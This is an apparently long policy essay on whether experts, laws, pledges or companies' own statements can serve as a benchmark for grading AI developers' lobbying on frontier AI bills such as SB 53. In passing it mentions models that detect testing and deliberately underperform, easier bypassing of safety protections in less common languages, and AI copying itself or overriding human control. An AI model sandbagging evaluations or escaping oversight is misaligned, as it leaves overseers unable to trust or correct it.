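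The panel's most recent publication is a brief on helping countries build AI capacity, dated November 20, 2026 in the UN Innovation Network's library entry, *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*. The panel found that countries can benefit from AI without training frontier models, and that people can get around models' safety protections more easily in some less widely used languages. The brief is useful to the governments that asked for it, but it does not help anyone judge a position on SB 53.

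### Measuring capability is easier than measuring danger

Researchers can measure in some detail what AI models do. The UN panel reports that the best score on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions, rose from 36 percent in 2023 to around 95 percent. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, it rose from 19 percent in January 2025 to 88 percent in 2026. The panel also uses two broader measures. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines about 40 tests into one scale, on which the leading models gained about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year since. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of the software tasks an agent can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. That length has been doubling every four to seven months.

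These measures have known faults. Models may have memorised the answers to published tests, and the best ones score so close to full marks on many tests that the scores no longer distinguish them. Some models can also detect when researchers are testing them and could deliberately underperform. Test designers can fix some of these faults with harder or private questions.

Measuring danger is the larger problem. The Paris limit is a temperature, and physicists can estimate how much warming a given quantity of emissions will cause. No one has a comparable rule for converting a capability score into a probability of catastrophe. A model that gains 10 points on the Epoch index is more capable and perhaps more dangerous, but the danger also depends on who can use the model, what safeguards surround it and how well potential victims can defend themselves. Some frontier AI developers have set risk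 thresholds and restricted models that exceed them, but the panel notes that the companies define these thresholds themselves, with no standard test or outside check.

The 2026 safety report has a similar gap in its four scenarios for AI progress to 2030, which come from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. They range from stagnation to accelerating improvement. Each starts from assumptions about technology and describes how capable AI might become. A climate modeller, by contrast, can start from a 1.5°C limit on warming and calculate how much coal the world can burn. The OECD scenarios help policymakers see what to prepare for, but a scorer cannot use them to work out whether compulsory audits would make the fastest scenario safer.

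Experts may disagree even when they assume the same scenario. The UN panel describes a recent exercise in which economists, AI researchers, policy professionals and experienced forecasters predicted AI's effect on American productivity. The median economist expected productivity growth of about 1.2 percent a year by 2030, or nearly 2 percent if AI advanced rapidly. Most of the disagreement remained when forecasters assumed the same rate of AI progress. Forecasts of unprecedented disasters are likely to differ at least as much, because forecasters cannot draw on the routine measurements and long records that exist for productivity.

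### How likely experts think a catastrophe is

Surveys come closest to estimating *p*, the probability of catastrophe without a new policy. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known one, conducted in late 2023 with 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. The median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The mean was about 16 percent, because a minority gave very high figures. But 68 percent thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones.

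A separate group gave a median of 10 percent when asked a narrower question, how likely the same outcome was to result from people's inability to control advanced AI. An event can't be less likely than one of the ways it could happen, so the wording seems to have changed the answers, and the respondents probably did not hold firm estimates. About 85 percent of the researchers invited did not take part, and they may think differently. Publishing at an AI conference also shows skill in AI research, which is a different skill from forecasting how societies will cope with the results.

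Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* Of these, 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, the argument that systems with very different goals would tend to seek power and resources to achieve those goals. Many of the experts therefore had not heard one of the standard arguments for the danger they were judging. Hearing it might not make them worry more, since some people who know the argument reject it.

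Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, go further and argue that policymakers should not rely on these probabilities at all. Actuaries can estimate the risk of house fires from past fires, and astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from physics. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no such record or theory, so their figures are personal judgements stated too precisely. This seems right about the figures, but policymakers still have to act on some view of the risk, and treating an unknown probability as zero is also a judgement.

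Grace and colleagues asked how likely a catastrophe is, which does not measure *q*. A better survey could ask the same people for that probability with and without a specific law in force. The answers would be rough and vary a good deal, but they would at least address the premise missing from the say-do accusation.

### More agreement on practices than on laws

Experts agree much more about what a careful developer should do. For *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues sent 50 statements about developers' conduct to 92 experts at AI companies, universities and civil society organisations. Fifty-one replied, and on average they agreed with every statement. Ninety-eight percent agreed at least somewhat that developers should assess risks before releasing a model, test it for dangerous capabilities, commission outside audits, restrict how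 people use it and have testers try to make it misbehave. Respondents from AI companies agreed more strongly on average than those from universities and civil society.

The sample helps to explain this result. Schuett and colleagues chose whom to invite, and they were unlikely to count people who think artificial general intelligence is a marketing term among the leading experts on its safety. The sample was also small, at 51 people. But it included staff from the AI companies, which makes the survey more useful for judging those companies, because a developer can hardly dismiss outside audits as an idea that only its critics hold.

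For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts about 27 measures. The experts came from a wider range of fields, including critical infrastructure, discrimination, democratic processes and weapons of mass destruction. Incident reporting combined with security information sharing, pre-release outside audits and pre-release risk assessments each received more than 60 percent agreement in all four areas of risk studied. This comes nearer to *q*, because the question was whether a measure would reduce the risk. But experts who call audits effective may expect them to lower a 10 percent risk to anywhere from 9.9 percent to 1 percent.

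More recent work continues to produce agreement on practices. Singapore's AI safety institute published *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) with a companion report that sets out ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents. They include least privilege (giving an agent only the access it needs for its task), audit trails, the ability to interrupt an agent, and human oversight. A developer could follow all ten principles and still oppose every AI bill in the country. In a November 2025 update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, 2025) found that governments had only a small number of governance frameworks for general-purpose AI, mostly concerned with transparency and risk assessment.

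Surveys about law tend to ask broad questions. In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, the Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 1,013 experts in the United States, found through AI conferences. Fifty-six percent worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much, almost the same share as among the public. This is evidence against a company's claim that experts want no regulation, but it doesn't show whether they would prefer SB 53, a federal statute or stronger privacy law.

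Support is lower for a strict limit. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed 475 people, most of them academics, for its *AAAI 2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research* (2025). Seventy percent opposed halting research aimed at artificial general intelligence until people have a way to fully control such systems, though 77 percent prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing general intelligence directly.

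Expert surveys may help a scorer more in checking a company's arguments than in grading its position on a bill. A developer might accept that outside audits are good practice and still oppose a law requiring them, because qualified auditors are scarce or because the drafters defined an audit badly. Experts' agreement that audits are good practice is evidence against a lobbyist who tells a committee that audits are pointless, but it does not answer the developer's objections or amount to an endorsement of the bill.

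### Proposed limits and who refused them

Some people have tried to supply the missing limit themselves. Maria Ressa, the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner who now co-chairs the UN panel with Bengio, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including Bengio and several employees of leading AI companies, as did more than 70 organisations. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines", meaning uses or behaviours of AI that no one should allow, with robust means of enforcing them. The organisers suggested examples, such as letting AI control nuclear weapons or copy itself without human approval. But the signatories did not commit to a particular list, so a company could sign and still argue that no bill now before a legislature concerns a real red line.

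The American government rejected the approach. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that same week that the United States opposed all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. It has kept to that position. In June 2026, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg said that governments should approach AI through opportunity instead of restriction (IANS, 2026, *US rejects global AI governance*). About twenty countries, including Germany and Canada, called in September for a global oversight body, and the United States abstained (Hallas, 2026, *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI*). *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted President Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with the position of China's leader, Xi Jinping. The two leaders did discuss AI at the White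 House that month (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*), though their dialogue is far from a shared limit.

The Superintelligence Statement, which the Future of Life Institute released in October 2025, is more definite. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform people at essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would end only once there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that developers can proceed safely and controllably. Bengio signed, as did Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of modern AI research, and public figures as different as Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. Tens of thousands of others later signed.

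The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign. In 2023 several of them had signed a one-sentence statement calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, but it committed them to no policy. They may still believe that statement and have declined to sign the later one because they think a ban would fail or would favour less careful developers. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objected that nobody can prove such a system safe without building it. He thought some authority would therefore have to build it under the ban, and that this concentration of power could be the greater danger.

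The statement has two further defects as a policy benchmark. The ban would end when scientists reach a consensus, but the signatories name no body to decide when that has happened. Several frontier AI developers also openly aim to build superintelligence, so they would all fail. The benchmark would barely distinguish between them, unlike InfluenceMap's standard, and a developer that backed SB 53 would look no better than one that fought it.

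*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) makes a narrower proposal than a ban on superintelligence. It argues for stopping at systems over which people keep some control. Its main concern is agents that can write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance, because such agents could override human control. Legislators could more easily turn this proposal into a rule, since they can inspect an agent's permissions today. But it remains the proposal of a few researchers, and no government has adopted it as a goal.

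The most plausible route to an agreed goal is slow. In 2027 the co-chairs of the UN's dialogue on AI governance will consult governments to reach "common understandings on priority areas". The UN General Assembly intends the result to feed into a wider review of its digital policy. A list of priorities would not set a limit, but it might give later negotiators a starting point, as earlier climate agreements did for the Paris Agreement.

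### Researchers who reject the premise

Some researchers don't think a benchmark for AI policy should start from the risk of catastrophe. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2024 that talk of AI as an existential threat was "complete B.S." In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations change slowly however fast the technology improves, and that this would leave time to respond. They argue that drastic measures to prevent a hypothetical superintelligence could make matters worse by concentrating power, and they prefer to make society better able to withstand harm.

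Rapid progress since then has cast doubt on part of this view, but more on what it says about capability than about adoption, where Narayanan and Kapoor expect the delay. Kapoor was in the writing group for both editions of the safety report, and Narayanan was a senior adviser to both. Bengio, who wants superintelligence banned for now, chaired them. People who disagree this much about policy could still agree on a summary of the evidence, but they would have been much less likely to agree on a list of laws that companies ought to support.

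Other researchers object that focusing on future catastrophe draws attention away from harm already under way. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote a well-known critique of large language models, made this case in March 2023 in reply to an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. They pointed to the exploitation of workers, the taking of data and the concentration of power in a few companies, and asked for regulation that would force companies to be transparent about their systems. Their benchmark would give weight to labour, privacy and discrimination law, and a developer could score well on SB 53 but badly on all of these. The two camps sometimes overlap, since Mitchell is also lead author on the paper arguing against fully autonomous agents.

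Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the panel defines AI as machine systems that perceive, learn and act, which leaves out the people who design and train them. He notes that elsewhere in its report the panel traces harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment. Under a lobbying standard based on what AI might do, a company's support for safety research would be a strong sign of good faith. If the standard were based on companies' decisions, the first test would be whether the company accepts liability for them.

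These objections make it unlikely that any single benchmark drawn from current science will be as widely accepted as the climate standard. They are less useful to a developer accused of contradicting itself. LeCun can oppose a law on catastrophic risk without contradicting himself because he has said he thinks the risk is imaginary, but a company that has told the public the risk is real cannot use his argument against the same law without taking back its warning.

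## Whether laws, codes and pledges can serve as the benchmark

Legislators in several places have already set minimum duties for frontier AI developers, even though scientists can't agree on how likely a catastrophe is. A scorer could use the duties that recur across these laws as the policy benchmark and check whether each company supported or opposed them. A developer that fought a bill because it required published safety plans would score badly, and one that asked for the requirement would score well. The scorer wouldn't have to estimate how much the plans improve safety.

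### Four duties that recur across nine frameworks

CSIS compared nine sets of rules and proposals for frontier AI, in an analysis that runs to June 2026. Six are American state bills: SB 1047, SB 53, the RAISE Act, SB 315, and two that were still pending in Michigan and Massachusetts. The others are the safety and security chapter of the EU Code of Practice, the pledges that companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and a framework that Anthropic proposed to legislators. Four measures appear in all nine:

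- Developers write a safety framework and keep it up to date.
- They publish it, with redactions if necessary.
- They assess what dangers each model poses.
- They take steps to reduce those dangers.

All nine except Anthropic's proposal also include security measures against theft or tampering, and all except the RAISE Act and the Seoul pledges protect whistleblowers.

CSIS also found that modest bills resembling what developers already did became law, while the most demanding ones failed or lost their demanding parts. None of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York kept SB 1047's shutdown requirement. Earlier versions of the RAISE Act would have required developers to hold back high-risk models, hire outside evaluators and protect whistleblowers, but legislators removed all three duties. Illinois, by contrast, kept its outside audit requirement.

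The table compares the three state laws with the EU Code, using CSIS's analysis and the statutory wording collected by the Future of Life Institute.

| Duty | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 315 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write and update a safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Assess risks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reduce risks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
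| Secure the model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report serious incidents | Yes, within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Yes, with the same 24-hour rule | Yes, with the same 24-hour rule | Yes, with deadlines that depend on the harm |
| Set risk thresholds | Describe any used to spot dangerous capabilities | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Set measurable limits on acceptable risk |
| Protect whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes | Basic measures, alongside a separate EU directive |
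| Use outside evaluators | Only disclose whether it did | Only disclose whether it did | Yes | Yes, with exceptions |

The row on thresholds matters most for finding a shared limit in these texts. The state laws require a developer to explain how it recognises a dangerous capability, but they let the developer set the threshold. The Code demands more, because signatories must set clear limits, justify them and add safety margins, but they still choose the limits themselves. Two companies could therefore comply fully while accepting very different amounts of risk.

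CSIS attributes the convergence to the same people taking part in several processes at once, so the nine frameworks are not nine independent judgments. Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the Code. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, was vice-chair of another working group and co-wrote the report on frontier AI that Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047. Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI gave their views throughout, while people from the Global South were largely absent. The agreement shows what this group could accept, but it is weaker evidence that the four measures are the right ones.

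### What companies have pledged

Voluntary pledges sometimes go further than the laws. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, announced in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish a safety framework, to define the point at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, and to withhold models whose risks they consider unacceptable. Twenty companies signed, by CSIS's count. They include seven of the nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 grading sheets: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Mistral and Z.ai. Mistral and Z.ai had not published the framework they promised. The other two developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba, did not sign, though both joined a Chinese set of commitments on testing and preventing misuse.

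The G7 countries took a similar approach in October 2023, when they issued a voluntary code of conduct under the Hiroshima process. The code lists 11 actions for developers of advanced AI, such as reducing risks throughout a model's life and publishing its capabilities and limitations. The OECD now collects companies' own accounts of how they follow the code. A scorer can quote these accounts, but companies can choose what to emphasise in them.

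Britain produced a more detailed list of 42 recommended practices days before the Bletchley summit in 2023, and six leading companies published their safety policies at the government's request. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues compared the policies with the list in *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*. A group of 15 researchers gave each company 2 points for each practice its policy met, 1 for each it "maybe" met and 0 for each it failed. Anthropic got 82 percent of the available points, Google DeepMind and Microsoft 75, OpenAI 74, Amazon 58 and Meta 48.

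A company rated "maybe" on every practice would have scored 50 percent, slightly more than Meta, without clearly meeting any of them. All six companies met the practice of doing research to advance AI safety, and the reviewers suspected that its wording was too vague. Anthropic lost points mainly on data, apparently because it took questions about training data to be about its users' data. The reviewers called their work a rapid review and published the spreadsheet so that readers could try different scores.

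They were also grading what companies had written about their own conduct, so Meta's low score and Anthropic's high score aren't evidence of what either company lobbied for or against.

Two pledges from the autumn of 2026 attracted different groups of companies. At the White House on September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to independent audits and stronger internal controls, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Six weeks later OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and six other companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing and ways to shut their models down, but Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that the text sets no shared limits on risk. Google and Meta signed only the White House text, and Microsoft signed only the Paris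 one. Both pledges include outside checks, so a missing signature doesn't by itself show that a company rejects such checks. A scorer who used either list of signatories as the benchmark would be grading companies at least partly on which government they preferred to be associated with.

### Who signed the EU Code, and what a signature means

The EU Code of Practice is closer to law than these pledges are, because it gives companies an officially recognised way to comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta declined to sign, and the Future of Life Institute found no public stance on it from Alibaba, DeepSeek or Z.ai.

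Whether a company signed the EU's General-Purpose AI (GPAI) Code of Practice is not a reliable measure of its support for regulation, because companies had other reasons to sign. The European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) offered signatories simpler compliance and more predictable enforcement. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that they could also expect smaller fines. Some companies signed but criticised the rules. xAI said that part of the EU AI Act and the Code promotes AI safety but called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach", according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Google warned in the same week that parts of the Act could have unintended consequences.

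The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a provider that doesn't sign the Code must still show by other means that it complies with the Act. The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives August 2026 as the start of the Commission's enforcement powers. Meta's refusal to sign is therefore good evidence that it disliked the Code, but showing that it opposed the duties in the Act would require evidence from its letters and consultation replies.

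xAI's partial signature is more informative than a simple yes or no. The company accepted the chapter on severe risks and turned down those on transparency and copyright, which lets a scorer match its position to a particular duty.

### Laws that companies have already reshaped

Any enacted law partly reflects the lobbying that went into it, so a scorer who uses that law as the benchmark may reward the developers who weakened it.

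In early 2024, before most of these laws existed, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* about regulatory capture, which they define as industry influence that produces policy against the public interest. Most of the experts feared weak rules or none, whereas older theories of capture predict that established companies will seek strict rules to keep competitors out. One expert pointed to attempts to weaken the EU AI Act by widening its exemption for open-source models and raising the computing threshold above which a model counts as advanced. Either change would have reduced the number of models subject to the Act's duties without changing the duties themselves.

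InfluenceMap's rule against benchmarks that industry has significantly reshaped would exclude some frontier AI laws more clearly than others. The RAISE Act would probably fail, since CSIS reports that legislators removed its requirement for outside evaluation after fierce opposition. SB 315 is a better candidate because its audit requirement survived. SB 53 is harder to judge because outside evaluation appeared only in its middle version. A scorer who compared only the first draft with the final law would miss the removal.

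Suppose one developer lobbied against outside evaluation in New York and then strongly endorsed the RAISE Act as signed, while another asked legislators to keep the evaluations and called the signed law too weak. InfluenceMap gives its top score both for strong support and for requests for something stronger. If the final text were the only benchmark, both developers would get that score, although they had wanted opposite things on the most disputed point.

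An earlier draft of a bill may have little authority as a benchmark for scoring companies. Sponsors can ask for more than they expect to get, and experts told CSIS that even firm European supporters of AI safety would have found SB 1047 too burdensome. Some changes also improve a bill. The RAISE Act once had a special rule for distilled models, which are smaller models that developers train on the output of larger ones. CSIS thinks New York's legislators dropped the rule because powerful small models made in other ways could have escaped it. A company that asked for that change might have been helping to improve the bill.

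A version of a bill that elected members have voted on is easier to justify as a benchmark than one that a sponsor has only introduced. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, six months before the governor signed it, so a scorer could compare what companies said about the June text with what they said about the final one. But if every version is compromised, someone scoring AI companies has no equivalent of the IPCC's findings to use instead.

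The idea of capture can't supply the missing benchmark. To call a weakened law a result of capture, a critic must first show that it goes against the public interest, and people disagree about what that is. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, but no other goal came up in more than seven. Most of the experts also doubted that American AI policy had been captured at that point. A scorer can record which duties a company asked legislators to remove, and whether legislators removed them, without deciding whether the result was capture.

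The White House accord is an easier case. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), citing accounts in Semafor and Politico, reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg conceived the accord and circulated the draft. Nvidia's chief executive and administration officials reportedly helped shape the text, which has no penalties or timeline. Meta's signature therefore shows only that Meta agrees with a document its own chief executive largely wrote.

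### Opposition above the minimum

Even a law that nobody had weakened would be a poor guide to how a company treats stronger proposals. If two developers both supported SB 53, but one then fought the yearly audit in SB 315 while the other testified for it, a scorer who checks only for the duties common to every state law would give them the same mark.

Established developers also give up little by supporting the floor. CSIS cites Oxford researchers who found that companies' published safety frameworks already matched much of the EU Code. In the inequality from the first section, the policy's cost *c* is small for a company that already does what the law requires, so the company might support the law even if it thought the danger was slight. Opposition is more revealing, because a company that fights a duty it already performs has to explain its objection. It may have a good one, such as a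 disproportionate penalty or a definition that covers the wrong models.

The four common duties may also be too weak a standard to matter much. CSIS calls the most widely accepted measures a "minimum common denominator" and cites ratings by SaferAI, a group that assesses developers' risk management, in which the best company scored 34 percent. It also discusses Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to restrict its Mythos model to vetted organisations because of the model's ability to find security flaws. No authority could have compelled that decision. A law requiring such restraint would go well beyond any state law now in force, and a developer could lobby against it without losing points on a scale that covers only the four duties.

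One way around this is to add levels above the floor. Outside audits are a reasonable first addition because Illinois requires them, the EU Code requires outside evaluation with exceptions, and the companies that signed the White House accord agreed to them voluntarily. The UN panel's finding on independent assessment also supports them. For higher levels, such as a duty to withhold dangerous models or shut them down, the scorer would have to argue that each was worth having. The scale would then lose the main advantage of using laws, which is that somebody else has already made the choice.

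### Governments that want different things

A scorer also has to decide whose law counts. The EU's rules cover more models and more kinds of harm than any American state law, and the US government has resisted both sets of rules. At a summit in India, it presented the "rejection of global governance" as part of its policy, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). It also accused the European Commission of forcing American companies to sign the Code, Bertuzzi reported. During the American G20 presidency in 2026, ministers from all G20 members endorsed the Carolina Principles, a non-binding text that favours light regulation by sector and advises against creating new regulators.

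An executive order in June 2026 set up a voluntary framework under which companies give federal officials access to the most capable models before release. But the framework was still confidential in September, when ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged President Trump to publish it, so outsiders can't use it to judge anyone's lobbying.

A company's score can reverse depending on which government's position is the benchmark. A developer that asks Congress to override state AI laws and replace them with light national rules agrees with the White House and opposes legislators in California, New York and Illinois. InfluenceMap could cite the Paris Agreement's goal when it set aside the EPA's position, but no AI agreement gives a scorer a similar reason to set aside the White House's position and keep California's.

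CSIS thinks the states and the administration disagree less than the rhetoric suggests. It argues that the state laws largely fit the administration's aims of stopping malicious use and securing powerful models, and that the bipartisan House draft of June 2026 borrows the states' core duties. The two sides do seem to agree on what AI companies should do. The federal government also wants secure, tested models, and at the White House it obtained promises of audits. But it disagrees with the states about whether these practices should be mandatory and who should regulate them, and those are the questions companies lobby on.

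### Where a floor still helps

Despite these weaknesses, a legal floor has qualities that the alternatives lack. It is public, so a company can read it before deciding what to say, and it is specific enough for a scorer to cite by section number. Elected legislators also voted for it, which is not true of an expert survey or a petition. Because several legislatures adopted the four duties, it is harder for a lobbyist to dismiss them as an activist's wish list.

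That authority is limited. A vote in Illinois doesn't oblige a company to favor the same law in Texas, and a company that opposes a bill before it passes is taking part in the process that gives laws their authority. The Seoul and Hiroshima texts have even less authority, because no legislature voted on them. The EU Code falls in between, because independent experts drafted it to help companies comply with an Act that elected representatives had passed.

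The floor works best for judging what companies do after a law has passed, especially on federal preemption. A scorer can check whether a national proposal keeps the duties that developers already owe in California, New York and Illinois. A bare moratorium on state laws would keep none of them, so a company that lobbied for one was asking for less than the floor. The FRONTIER Act, the House bill introduced in July, appears to keep most of them and would extend audits beyond Illinois, so supporting it would not count against a company, even though the bill would limit the states. A scorer can make this comparison by reading the texts, without knowing the ideal AI policy.

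### What the Manchester Compact would add

On November 30, 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety that could supply part of what these laws lack. Britain, which takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, wants members to adopt it. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. And AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

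Some guardrails would help a scorer more than others. Openness and incident reporting are already part of the floor. Independent checking would raise it, because California and New York require developers only to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. The guardrail on human control is the most ambitious, since it would give governments a common goal for AI, as the Paris Agreement did for warming. But unlike the Paris goal, it includes no number, so companies with very different policies could all claim to support the Compact. The guardrail on serving the public good is too general to score.

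Much depends on the details that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has been asked to draft. It is due to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. If governments adopted the Compact and had the institute or a similar body carry it out, scorers would have something close to InfluenceMap's government benchmark. But the institute couldn't replace the IPCC. In a letter quoted in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026), it said there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, so it is unclear how far any standard would reduce the danger.

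Agreement is a long way off. Burnham is aiming for the leaders' summit in November 2027, though he concedes the world can't wait that long to act. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of reporting by Politico, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies among the obstacles. Britain has no AI statute to offer as a model. A parliamentary committee called for one in September, but Burnham wants international principles first. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government has set no timetable for a bill.

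A Compact without the United States could still be useful, because a scorer could hold companies to it if they had endorsed it, much as critics hold ExxonMobil to the Paris goal. But the Compact could be weakened before anyone signs it. Burnham has already discussed AI with the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind and plans to speak to OpenAI's. Consulting them is sensible, since they know the most about their models, but scorers should keep a copy of the institute's first draft. If the final standards are weaker, scorers will need that draft to work out which companies asked for the changes.

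## Whether a company's own statements about risk can serve instead

Critics who have no agreed outside standard can still use the own-words test, which means judging a company's lobbying against its own published beliefs, proposals and promises. Critics of ExxonMobil use a version of it when they cite the company's support for the Paris Agreement. Critics who use the test don't have to wait for a scientific consensus or side with either the White House or California, and the company can hardly object that they have applied somebody else's values.

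How much the test proves depends on whether the critic quotes a belief about risk, a policy proposal or a promise. A chief executive who calls AI dangerous is stating a belief. A proposal is something the company wants government to do, and a promise is something the company says it will do itself. Lobbying can contradict a proposal directly, but it contradicts a belief only if the critic adds premises about what the law would achieve. Promises are less clear-cut. A company that promises outside audits and then fights a law requiring them hasn't broken its promise, but it should explain why it opposes the law.

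### What companies have said

Of the statements companies make about risk, beliefs are the easiest to find and the least useful for judging their lobbying. In October 2023, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis said that people must take the risks of AI as seriously as climate change and respond with less delay. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg was less alarmed in a 2024 podcast interview quoted by the Future of Life Institute. He called deception by AI systems one of the "longer-term theoretical risks", though he thought the concern about bioweapons made sense. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French developer Mistral, told the *New York Times* in April 2024 that he did not believe in artificial general intelligence. Hassabis's remark suggests that he should want governments to act soon, but none of the three statements would help a critic decide whether the speaker ought to support SB 53.

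OpenAI's specific proposals have changed. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, urged US senators to adopt federal licensing and external audits. Two years later he told lawmakers that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. A licence is a form of government approval, so this was a reversal. It was not necessarily hypocritical, because Altman may have changed his mind, but the two statements don't show which of his beliefs changed. He might have come to think the danger smaller, licensing less effective, or the harm from falling behind China greater. The Future of Life Institute noticed a more optimistic tone in his recent writing, which fits a lower estimate of the danger, while his reference to American leadership fits a greater concern about China.

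OpenAI has since moved back towards binding law. In June 2026 it published a federal blueprint that would write the main state laws, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, into national law, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. In September OpenAI's head of global affairs asked Congress for mandatory national rules. Those listed in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) include common testing, independent assessment, cybersecurity protections and incident reporting, but not a licence.

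Anthropic's current proposal is closer to what Altman requested in 2023. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, compared frontier models with aircraft and proposed rules like those of the Federal Aviation Administration. A qualified third party would test every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks. If Anthropic lobbied to make such tests voluntary, a critic could quote this proposal against it without estimating how much testing reduces the danger.

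In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic in September 2026 to embedded evaluators, outside experts who have ongoing access much like an employee's and check whether the company follows its safety practices. He also called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies. Anthropic gains if its rivals have to take on a burden it has already accepted, so the call is weak evidence of selflessness. Still, the position is clear, and critics can hold the company to it if a legislator puts it in a bill.

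### Conditional support for slowing down

In 2023 OpenAI's leaders Altman, Brockman and Sutskever argued in *Governance of superintelligence* that trying to stop superintelligence would be "unintuitively risky and difficult" and would take something like a global surveillance regime. By 2026 Altman and Pachocki, in *Built for broad benefit*, wanted an international organisation that could coordinate action, "including slowing frontier development when needed". The same document made an automated AI researcher one of OpenAI's main goals, on the grounds that people would need AI's help to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend.

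Amodei went further in September and wrote that developers must slow the pace at which they improve their models, though he explained that this did not mean halting training. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe it was impossible to build AI safely. At the end of November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future.

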